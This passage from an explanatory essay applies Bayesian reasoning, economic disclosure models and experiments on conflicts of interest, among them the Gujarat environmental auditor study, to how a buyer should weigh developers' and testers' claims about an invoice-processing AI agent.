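| The same operator, less candid | 0.7% | 20% | 4.9 | 83% |
| Operator, 10,000 jobs, notices 1% of double payments | 90% | 0 | 1.1 | 53% |

The honest tester's report is almost useless here, because a 200-job test would usually contain no double payment. A favorable report from an operator that checks its bank statements is far better evidence, even though the operator might conceal what it finds. It would have to hide the fault about 82% of the time before its report was as weak as the tester's. But if the operator notices only one double payment in a hundred, its report is weaker evidence than the tester's.

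The formula also shows what would make each party's report more useful. The developer has all the exposure it needs, but cutting its chance of hiding the fault from 80% to 10% would raise its ratio from 1.25 to 10. The tester needs more jobs, or tasks chosen to trigger the fault, such as two copies of the same bill. Making the tester more independent would not help, because it is already honest.

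### Two testers and one set of tasks

If two testers work separately, the wholesaler can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a task set is so easy that any agent passes it. On a sound task set, a good agent always passes and a bad agent passes 10% of the time by luck. A bad agent then passes one tester's test with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Passes from two testers with separate task sets have a combined ratio of 12.8, which raises the wholesaler's belief that the agent is good from 50% to 93%.

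If the two testers share a task set, they also share the risk that it is too easy. A bad agent passes both tests with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10², or 0.208. The combined ratio is 4.8 and belief reaches 83%, so the pair provides about as much evidence as 1.2 separate testers. Even a hundred testers using those tasks could not raise the ratio above 5, because adding testers reduces only the error that comes from luck.

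Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people revise their beliefs as the Bovens and Hartmann model recommends, both when sources are independent and when they share a background, and found support for the model. Their participants were told how the sources were related, which buyers of AI agents often have to find out themselves.

### Talk that costs nothing

So far the wholesaler has had to guess how often a developer would praise a bad agent. Economists try to derive that rate from what the speaker wants. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models into those where the speaker can say anything without penalty and those where the speaker can withhold information but can't falsify it.

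Crawford and Sobel (1982) founded the first group with *Strategic Information Transmission*. To apply their model to the wholesaler, let *t* be the share of its invoices that it should hand to the agent. The developer knows *t*, while the wholesaler considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The wholesaler wants to hand over exactly *t*. The developer, which earns a fee on each invoice, wants *t* + 0.05. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred share. The developer sends a message that nobody can check, and the wholesaler then decides.

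The wholesaler can't take exact numbers at face value. If it did, a developer that knew *t* was 0.40 would say 0.45. The wholesaler would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would add more, and the numbers would lose their meaning. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. In this example the most informative equilibrium has three:

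- If *t* is below 0.13, the developer in effect says "use it for a little", and the wholesaler hands over 7% of its invoices.
- If *t* is between 0.13 and 0.47, the message is "use it for some", and the wholesaler hands over 30%.
- If *t* is above 0.47, the message is "use it for most", and the wholesaler hands over 73%.

At each boundary, the developer has no reason to exaggerate. At *t* = 0.133, it would like the wholesaler to hand over 18.3%, which is midway between 6.7% and 30%, so it gains nothing by moving up to the next message. The top interval is four times as wide as the bottom one, so bad news is more precise than good news, even though the developer can lie freely.

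Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In the example, once the developer wants the wholesaler to hand over 25 percentage points more than it should, talk conveys nothing. Talk can also fail when interests are close, because there is always an equilibrium in which the developer says anything and the wholesaler ignores it. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that the interval equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

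Several of these assumptions fit AI agents badly. The developer doesn't know *t*, because it hasn't seen the wholesaler's invoices. The wholesaler doesn't know how far the developer's wishes differ from its own, since one developer may need any sale it can get this quarter while another wants a customer for ten years. And making a claim carries some risk for the developer if customers can later compare it with their own error counts.

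*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes variants that relax some of these assumptions. In one by Morgan and Stocken, the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias, and a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal the truth exactly when the news is bad enough. In another, by Olszewski, the listener has some private information and some speakers always tell the truth. If the other speakers want strongly enough to seem honest, everyone tells the truth. The wholesaler's old invoices with known answers serve as this private information, provided the wholesaler tells the developer that it will check.

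### When silence is bad news

The second group of models gives a much more hopeful result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and can say as little as it likes but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if it has no competitors and will never see these buyers again.

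The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose developers have verified scores of 70, 80, 90 or 98 on foreign-currency invoices, all equally common, and each can publish its score or stay silent. The developer with 98 publishes. Buyers then expect a silent developer to have scored 80 on average, so the one with 90 publishes too. That lowers the expected score of a silent developer to 75, so the one with 80 also publishes. Only the developer with 70 has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer its score from its silence.

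Milgrom proves a general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so no salesman will accept a buyer's estimate lower than the one full disclosure would produce. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average. If none is too low, none can be too high, so each equals the estimate full disclosure would give.

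The result holds only if buyers can check the claims. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "98% accurate" is closer to the doctor's claim, but it becomes more like the orange count when stated as "490 of these 500 published invoices, with one attempt each."

It also requires buyers to know what evidence the seller has. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Of the assumptions, this one fails most seriously for AI agents, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Suppose the developer has tested foreign-currency invoices with probability *q*, and would publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A developer with a bad agent then always stays silent, while one with a good agent stays silent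 only if it hasn't tested, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 − *q*. If *q* is 90%, silence lowers belief from 50% to 9%, as much as the developer's admission did earlier. If *q* is 10%, belief falls only to 47%, so hiding a bad result does the developer almost no harm.

A buyer can therefore learn more from an undisclosed result if it knows which tests the developer ran. The wholesaler could ask the developer for a signed list of every test it ran, with or without the scores. If foreign-currency invoices are on the list and the score is missing, *q* is 1 and the wholesaler can assume the worst.

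Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only part of a long report, say five results out of forty. In one equilibrium the salesman shows the five best, and the buyer assumes that none of the other 35 is better than the worst of those five. A wholesaler reading a developer's chosen highlights should make the same assumption, and should pick a few of the results itself if the developer allows it.

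A developer that publishes every result may still be able to choose the test. Economists usually illustrate this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation, but the same numbers apply to an agent. Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent is good and will buy if the chance reaches 50%. The developer designs a test that every good agent passes and that three in seven bad agents also pass. A pass then raises the wholesaler's belief to exactly 50%, so it buys. Agents pass 60% of the time, although only 30% are good, and half of the purchases are mistakes. The wholesaler knows all this and has reasoned correctly, so to do better it needs someone other than the developer to choose the tasks.

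Grossman suggests warranties for cases where nobody can check quality. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a factory built a car, but they can see when it breaks down. Buyers who dislike risk should infer that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. This adds a second purpose to Guerrero's proposal that experts should have a stake in being right, since refusing the stake is itself evidence. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. An invoice agent may also fail because the wholesaler scanned the bills badly or gave it poor instructions, so a good developer might have a legitimate reason to refuse to offer full cover.

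### Setting interested parties against each other

Developers, testers and operators with competing interests might bring out the evidence about an AI agent, as opposing sides do in court. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models this kind of competition when the parties supply verifiable information. In the model, competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker understands the parties' motives and is well informed about what matters, because one interested party's silence then reveals enough. For a decision maker who lacks that understanding or knowledge, competition is generally not sufficient, though it helps most when the parties' interests are strongly opposed.

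*Paul Milgrom*, an encyclopedia article on the economist, gives conditions under which even a naive decision maker reaches the right decision. The parties must be equally well informed, both must hold verifiable evidence, and one of them must prefer the decision that full information would produce. Suppose the developer and a rival both have the agent's foreign-currency results, which are bad. The developer withholds them, and the wholesaler is about to buy because it doesn't suspect that the silence hides bad results. The rival gains if the wholesaler changes its mind, so it discloses the results, and the wholesaler doesn't need to infer anything from the developer's silence.

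The condition of equal information usually fails for AI agents, because neither a rival nor most outside testers can see the developer's internal records. The parties' interests may not be opposed enough either. If the developer and a reselling operator both know about a fault and both profit from sales, the wholesaler could hear from both without learning of it.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which speakers reveal less when the listener has other speakers or better outside information, and the listener can end up worse off. In other settings, the same mechanism makes speakers reveal more. So the wholesaler can't assume that a third report will improve on two. It should look for a party that knows about the failures and would gain by exposing them, such as a former customer that has the logs and wants its money back. That customer may exaggerate, but the wholesaler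 can check the logs.

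## Laboratory experiments on conflicts of interest and their disclosure

The formal models assume that a developer that praises a bad agent knows the agent is bad. Psychologists have tested whether people with a stake in an answer believe what they say. If they do, the wholesaler's source may be sincerely wrong, and asking whether the source is honest won't reveal the problem.

### The value of E-Settle

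Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 112 people, with an average age of 24, through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers in Pittsburgh. They worked in groups of four: the buyer of a company, its seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same packet about E-Settle, a firm that settled disputes online and that a larger firm wanted to buy. The buyer and seller each announced what they thought E-Settle was worth. The advisers then reviewed their clients' figures and publicly stated the most a buyer should consider paying and the least a seller should consider accepting.

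The advisers also gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter would see, and were asked to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of that, so even those who had only been arguing a client's case had a reason to give their real estimate.

The sellers' advisers privately valued E-Settle at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was slightly wider than the gaps between the two sides' public recommendations, which were $7.4 million for the highest price and $6.8 million for the lowest.

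Some advisers received a fixed fee of $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client for future business. The method of payment did not significantly affect the private valuations, but it did affect what advisers told their clients. About half of the advisers in the first two groups endorsed the client's figure without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. About two-thirds of the changes this last group proposed would have made the client's figure more extreme.

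The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their private figures by $0.13 million on average, but those figures averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. Advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and those close to the professors' figure were no more likely to bet than those far off.

In an experiment with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The private gap was $5.2 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client did not widen it significantly. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but that difference could have been due to chance.

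These results don't prove that the advisers believed their private figures. They may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said in public, and $3 is a small reward for abandoning a position. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. That reply is good enough for the wholesaler, which would get a slanted figure either way. A more serious limitation is that the advisers began as open advocates for one side, which makes them more like a developer's sales engineers than an outside tester.

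### Auditors and business valuers

The same paper reports an experiment with 139 auditors, whose job is to be impartial. They worked at one of the Big Four accounting firms and had an average of five years' experience. They judged five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as whether a sporting goods chain could count lifetime membership fees as income in the year it received them. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor.

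The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. Their own calculations of the correct figures leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. The eight-point difference in approvals is modest, but it was caused by only a few words on paper, with no real client or fee. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction in the Enron scandal.

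More experienced people show a similar effect. Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues (2020), in *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, asked 186 valuation specialists, with an average of about 18 years' experience, to review a valuation of a failing advertising agency. Their adjustments favored whichever side had hired them. A second experiment, in which the valuation came from an independent valuer instead of the opposing side, also found bias toward the client. But participants in the first experiment were told that their client thought the valuation far too high or far too low, and were asked to look critically at the other side's assumptions, so some may have been following instructions.

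Broekema and colleagues also describe a real dispute over the 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell. Two respected experts used the same method, but the one working for the dissatisfied shareholders valued the company at $28.61 a share and the other side's expert valued it at $12.68. The difference came to about $28 billion. The figures alone don't show whether either expert was insincere. Broekema and colleagues cite some evidence that expertise and strong professional norms can reduce this bias, so it would be wrong to assume that it affects every paid expert equally.

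### Drifting without noticing

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), call the process behind such judgments moral seduction. In their theory, pressures to slant conclusions build up gradually, and most professionals don't notice how far they have moved. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject what a client has prepared. Auditors then defend what they have approved.

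Their example runs over four years. In the first, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together. A tester of invoice agents could take the same path, starting by agreeing that a missing reference number doesn't count as a failure.

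Economists had usually pictured an auditor who chooses between auditing thoroughly and colluding with the managers. Crawford and Sobel's speaker similarly knows the truth and picks the message that serves it best, but under moral seduction the speaker may no longer know the truth.

How much a penalty helps depends heavily on whether the tester deliberately hides faults or sincerely misses them. The previous section separated these two ways a bad agent can get a favorable report. Suppose a tester always praises good agents and praises bad ones 60% of the time, so that its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If it sees every fault and deliberately hides 60% of them, a fine that cuts hiding to 10% raises the ratio to 10. If it sincerely explains away 60% of the faults and hides none, the fine has no effect and the ratio stays at 1.7.

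Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that penalties only weakly deter even people who know what they are doing, because losing a client is immediate and certain, while punishment is distant and may never come. They also criticize the search for a "smoking gun", since no memo or email will prove an auditor's corrupt intent if the bias is unconscious. Members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for such proof in hearings in 2000, and accounting lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by the consulting work that auditors sold to the same clients.

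They would rather change the auditor's situation. They suggest that companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, so that the new auditor has no past decisions to defend. They also want stronger legal protection for internal groups that enforce standards. Arthur Andersen had such a group, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron. People reason more carefully when they must answer to someone whose respect they want and whose opinion they can't guess, but a tester who reports to the developer can easily guess what the developer hopes to hear.

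Many experiments support separate parts of the theory, but the four-year story is a hypothesis, and the E-Settle experiments show a quick shift rather than a slow drift. Half of the auditors saw the company's figures before working out their own, and the other half worked out their own first. The order made no significant difference. That doesn't fit the theory well, since the order might have mattered if people go along more easily with somebody else's proposal.

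### Warning the listener

Since conflicts are hard to remove, regulators and professions often settle for disclosure to the listener. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this helps. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as advisers or listeners and estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners received an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimate was to its true value.

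Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. Others earned more when the listener guessed too high, and in half of these cases the listener saw this disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. The true average value was $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener told |
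|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Listeners trusted the suggestions less, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. Listeners' errors became significantly larger, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the drop in earnings just missed statistical significance. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because guesses that were too high and too low canceled out.

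Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect Cain and colleagues call moral licensing.

These advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating. Their private estimates hardly differed between the groups, while private valuations of E-Settle had differed by millions. Conflicts of interest can evidently distort what people say, what they believe, or both. The advisers in the jar experiment had handled the jar and had no client to be loyal to, which may be why they kept their beliefs separate from their advice.

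Listeners have difficulty because people can't easily ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. A wholesaler that has read "98%" in a brochure may find it hard to imagine an agent that gets 80% right, even if the wholesaler knows who wrote the brochure.

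The jar experiment was flawed because everyone tended to underestimate the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and a listener who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Listeners kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates without disclosure and about $52,000 above them with it. Listeners who received the disclosure discounted the advice significantly more, but not enough, and earned over a third less than those who didn't.

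Cain warns against concluding that disclosure usually does harm. Disclosure should help listeners who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors who regularly deal with conflicted advisers. Few first-time buyers of AI agents have that experience.

The finding that advisers give more biased advice when their conflicts of interest are disclosed has been replicated. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and FORRT's replication atlas lists one direct replication, which it counts as successful. The effects on listeners are less certain. Neither the original nor the replication found much evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate, but the pooled results showed that it left them financially worse off.

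### When disclosure helps

The listeners in these experiments had to make an estimate and could not punish a bad adviser. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) let them decline to guess and let them punish the adviser. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor received 100 points and could put any number of them into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor guessed a hidden number to within 10, and otherwise lost half its value. The adviser knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so unbiased advice was 38. But the adviser earned more the higher the investor guessed, as long as the investor invested something.

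Some investors could also commit in advance to punishing bad advice. If they lost money, they would pay 10 points, and the adviser would lose 25 points if the suggestion had been more than 10 away from the true number.

| Investor told of the conflict? | Punishment possible? | Average bias in advice | Average error in investor's guess | Investor's earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | 22 | 93 |
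| No | Yes | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Yes | No | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure alone did not make advice worse, although it had in the experiment with the jars. Advice improved slightly, but that could have been due to chance. One reason for the difference from the jars may be that investors could decline to invest. When they knew about the conflict and could not punish the adviser, 22% of them invested nothing, so the adviser lost the whole bonus. Disclosure and punishment together halved the bias.

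The threat worked even though only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to punish. Raising an investor's guess by 25 would have earned the adviser 10 points, while a 15% chance of losing 25 points is an average loss of less than four. Advisers must have expected more punishment than they would have faced, or disliked the idea of being punished. The investors did better because they received better advice, although they were no better at correcting biased advice than Cain's listeners had been.

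This doesn't contradict moral seduction theory, because the advisers knew the right answer. Their bias was therefore deliberate, and penalties should work against deliberate bias. Church and Kuang acknowledge that the punishment in their experiment was also unusually certain, because the rules defined bad advice exactly. In real markets, an investor may struggle to prove that bad advice wasn't bad luck. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, make a related criticism of experiments that favor disclosure, arguing that disclosure works best where the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

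A contract could come close to these conditions if it gave the developer the kind of stake that Guerrero recommends and defined errors exactly, for example with a fixed refund for every payment to the wrong supplier.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the direction of the conflict. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, studied experienced professional valuers. When the conflict gave valuers a reason to favor their current client, disclosing it increased their bias toward that client. When it gave them a reason to act against the client, they moved their valuations in the client's favor, as if to demonstrate their loyalty, and disclosure made no further difference. If the same holds for AI testers, disclosure would be least useful in the most common case, where a developer pays a tester and both would welcome a good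 result.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. In a series of studies, disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Disclosure seems to remind advisers which norm applies. Medicine and auditing have had a long time to establish such norms, but AI agent testing is much newer, and a tester may be unsure whether its client is the developer that pays or the buyer that reads the report.

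### Do real readers use the information?

Disclosure can also fail because readers do nothing with it. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. For each manuscript, some reviewers saw the authors' declarations of interests and others did not. The average quality score was 2.74 out of 5 from reviewers who saw the declarations and 2.70 from those who did not. Even when the authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, a difference that favored the authors and could easily be chance.

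The reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what scores they would have given in the other group, their answers almost matched their actual scores. The trial shows that the declarations didn't change the scores. It doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong not to adjust them, since a paper by a conflicted author may be sound. In most earlier studies, which used short invented abstracts, clinicians had said that a declared conflict made research less credible to them. Those clinicians may have realized what the researchers were looking for.

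Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would now openly deny the adviser a benefit. A purchasing manager who knows that a friendly consultant earns a commission on an AI agent may feel the same pressure to buy it. Sah's review *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) adds that people can take a declared connection as a sign of expertise, and it recommends resolving conflicts instead of only revealing them.

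Disclosure can also hurt honest advisers. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but still had to declare a conflict, and called the damage to the relationship a "disclosure penalty". A careful tester that lists every payment from developers could therefore look worse than a careless one that lists none.

Laws that require drug companies to publish their payments to doctors have had mixed results. Studies cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

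### From jars of coins to AI agents

The researchers in these experiments assigned the roles, so participants didn't end up advising the seller of E-Settle because they already admired the company. The role itself must have caused the gap. Comparisons of real reports, such as those on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, can't easily establish cause, because sponsors may pick the products they expect to do well.

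The size of these effects may be different among real testers. Most participants were students or other young adults who took part in a single sitting and stood to gain a few dollars. The results for auditors and valuers show that professionals are also susceptible, but they were judging cases on paper. Real testers have reputations, colleagues and possible lawsuits to consider, which may restrain them. They also have careers and friendships that depend on developers, and their judgment could drift over years. Experiments this short cannot show which influences are stronger.

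A client's wishes can also influence the valuation of a young internet company more easily than a test of an AI agent, because the company's value is largely a matter of opinion, while whether an agent paid the right supplier is usually a matter of fact. A conflict of interest should therefore do less damage to a count made under rules that the tester published in advance. It could do more damage when the tester decides which invoices to include, whether to rerun a job after a tool breaks, or whether to call a failure serious.

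If a tester declares that the developer paid it, as some evaluators now do in published statements, the wholesaler should ask for the list of runs that the tester excluded or regraded, and have its bookkeeper look at those first. It shouldn't lower the 90% to a figure that feels safer, because the experiments suggest that people are bad at such corrections.

In a closer, inexpensive experiment, researchers could give AI testers the same 200 records of an agent's work, tell a random half of the testers that the developer had hired them and the rest that a buyer had, and compare how many failures each group counted. This would show whether the role alone affects grading, but not what happens when a tester can lose a developer's business. To learn that, researchers would have to change who appoints and pays real inspectors, as they did with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

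## Field evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The auditors were working professionals with businesses to protect, and the researchers could compare their reports with repeat measurements of the same chimneys and drains.

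### Safeguards on paper

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

The court's rules already included several protections against conflicts of interest. Each audit team needs four members with suitable degrees, and the regulator must recertify the team every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation to counter moral seduction. An auditor who files an inaccurate report can lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants can become void.

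Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants in the ordinary system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the samples for what plants paid them. The regulator did little more than formally review the reports, though it punished violations that its own inspectors found. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

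### What the experiment changed

The reform had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

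The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant with the same standard procedures, typically ten days after the auditor. Toward the end of the second year, they also repeated readings at plants in the ordinary system, where auditors had no reason to expect a second measurement. The researchers could therefore check both groups of auditors the same way.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. If the other plants had really kept their emissions just under the limit, the engineers would have found them in the band too. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to pick one that is legal but not suspiciously low.

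The table covers all the air and water pollutants. Its last two rows apply the likelihood ratio to the experiment's figures, assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
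| Chance that an auditor passes a reading over the limit | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

Duflo and colleagues treat the gap as false reporting, so 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this share by about 80%. If a regulator had initially thought a plant was equally likely to be over or under the limit, a pass from an ordinary auditor would have made the regulator only 61% confident that the plant was under it, compared with 88% after a pass from an auditor in the reformed system.

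Pollution varies from week to week, so some of the disagreement between auditors and engineers must be honest. But honest differences would go in both directions, and the ordinary auditors' readings were systematically low. Some false reporting continued after the reform. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

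### The same auditors under both systems

Audit firms had to volunteer for the reform, so its results could reflect more honest auditors signing up. The volunteers offered more capacity than the researchers needed, so the researchers assigned plants to them at random, in proportion to how many certified teams each firm had. Firms could use their remaining capacity to work for ordinary clients. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second, which makes it possible to compare the same firm's work under each system.

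Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed one. This can't be explained by differences in honesty between firms, or by better equipment bought with the higher fees, since firms could have used that equipment for their ordinary clients too.

This comparison uses over 13,000 readings that auditors reported, without adjusting for how dirty each plant really was. The researchers could make that adjustment for only about 1,100 readings, which engineers had repeated. With that adjustment, the reform removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting across all firms. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the estimated improvement was about half of the original under-reporting. The evidence for this estimate was weaker, because a difference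 at least that large would have appeared by chance about 12% of the time if the reform had done nothing.

The result complicates Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records. An auditor in Gujarat could have earned an excellent record at plants where engineers might check its work and still have filed false reports for a factory that hired it directly. A wholesaler that finds a tester's past reports accurate should therefore ask who appointed and paid the tester for them, and whether the terms are the same this time.

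### Why nobody can credit one part of the reform

The researchers applied all four changes to the same plants, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still make up the readings, or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checking. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees might be unable to pay the laboratory.

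The pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then rose when the new pay began by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings usually vary. Reports from ordinary plants showed no such jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else that changed for the reformed plants at the same time could also have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after engineers had visited one of their clients, presumably because the auditors realized that somebody might be checking their work.

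Paying AI testers from a common fund would copy only one of the four parts. If developers still chose the testers and nobody repeated the tests, the Gujarat results would be a poor guide to what the fund would achieve.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, which is still statistically significant.

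The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in less than 10% of cases. For readings over ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported their readings honestly.

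Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they say these estimates are far from definitive. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, reports that in January 2015 the regulator adopted new rules under which auditors are assigned at random and their work is double-checked. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the benefits could shrink over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

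### Who pays for a credit rating

The evidence from Gujarat is strong on cause and effect but comes from small audit firms in one Indian state. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, are much larger and better known. Most once sold their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s the leading agencies have charged the borrowers instead.

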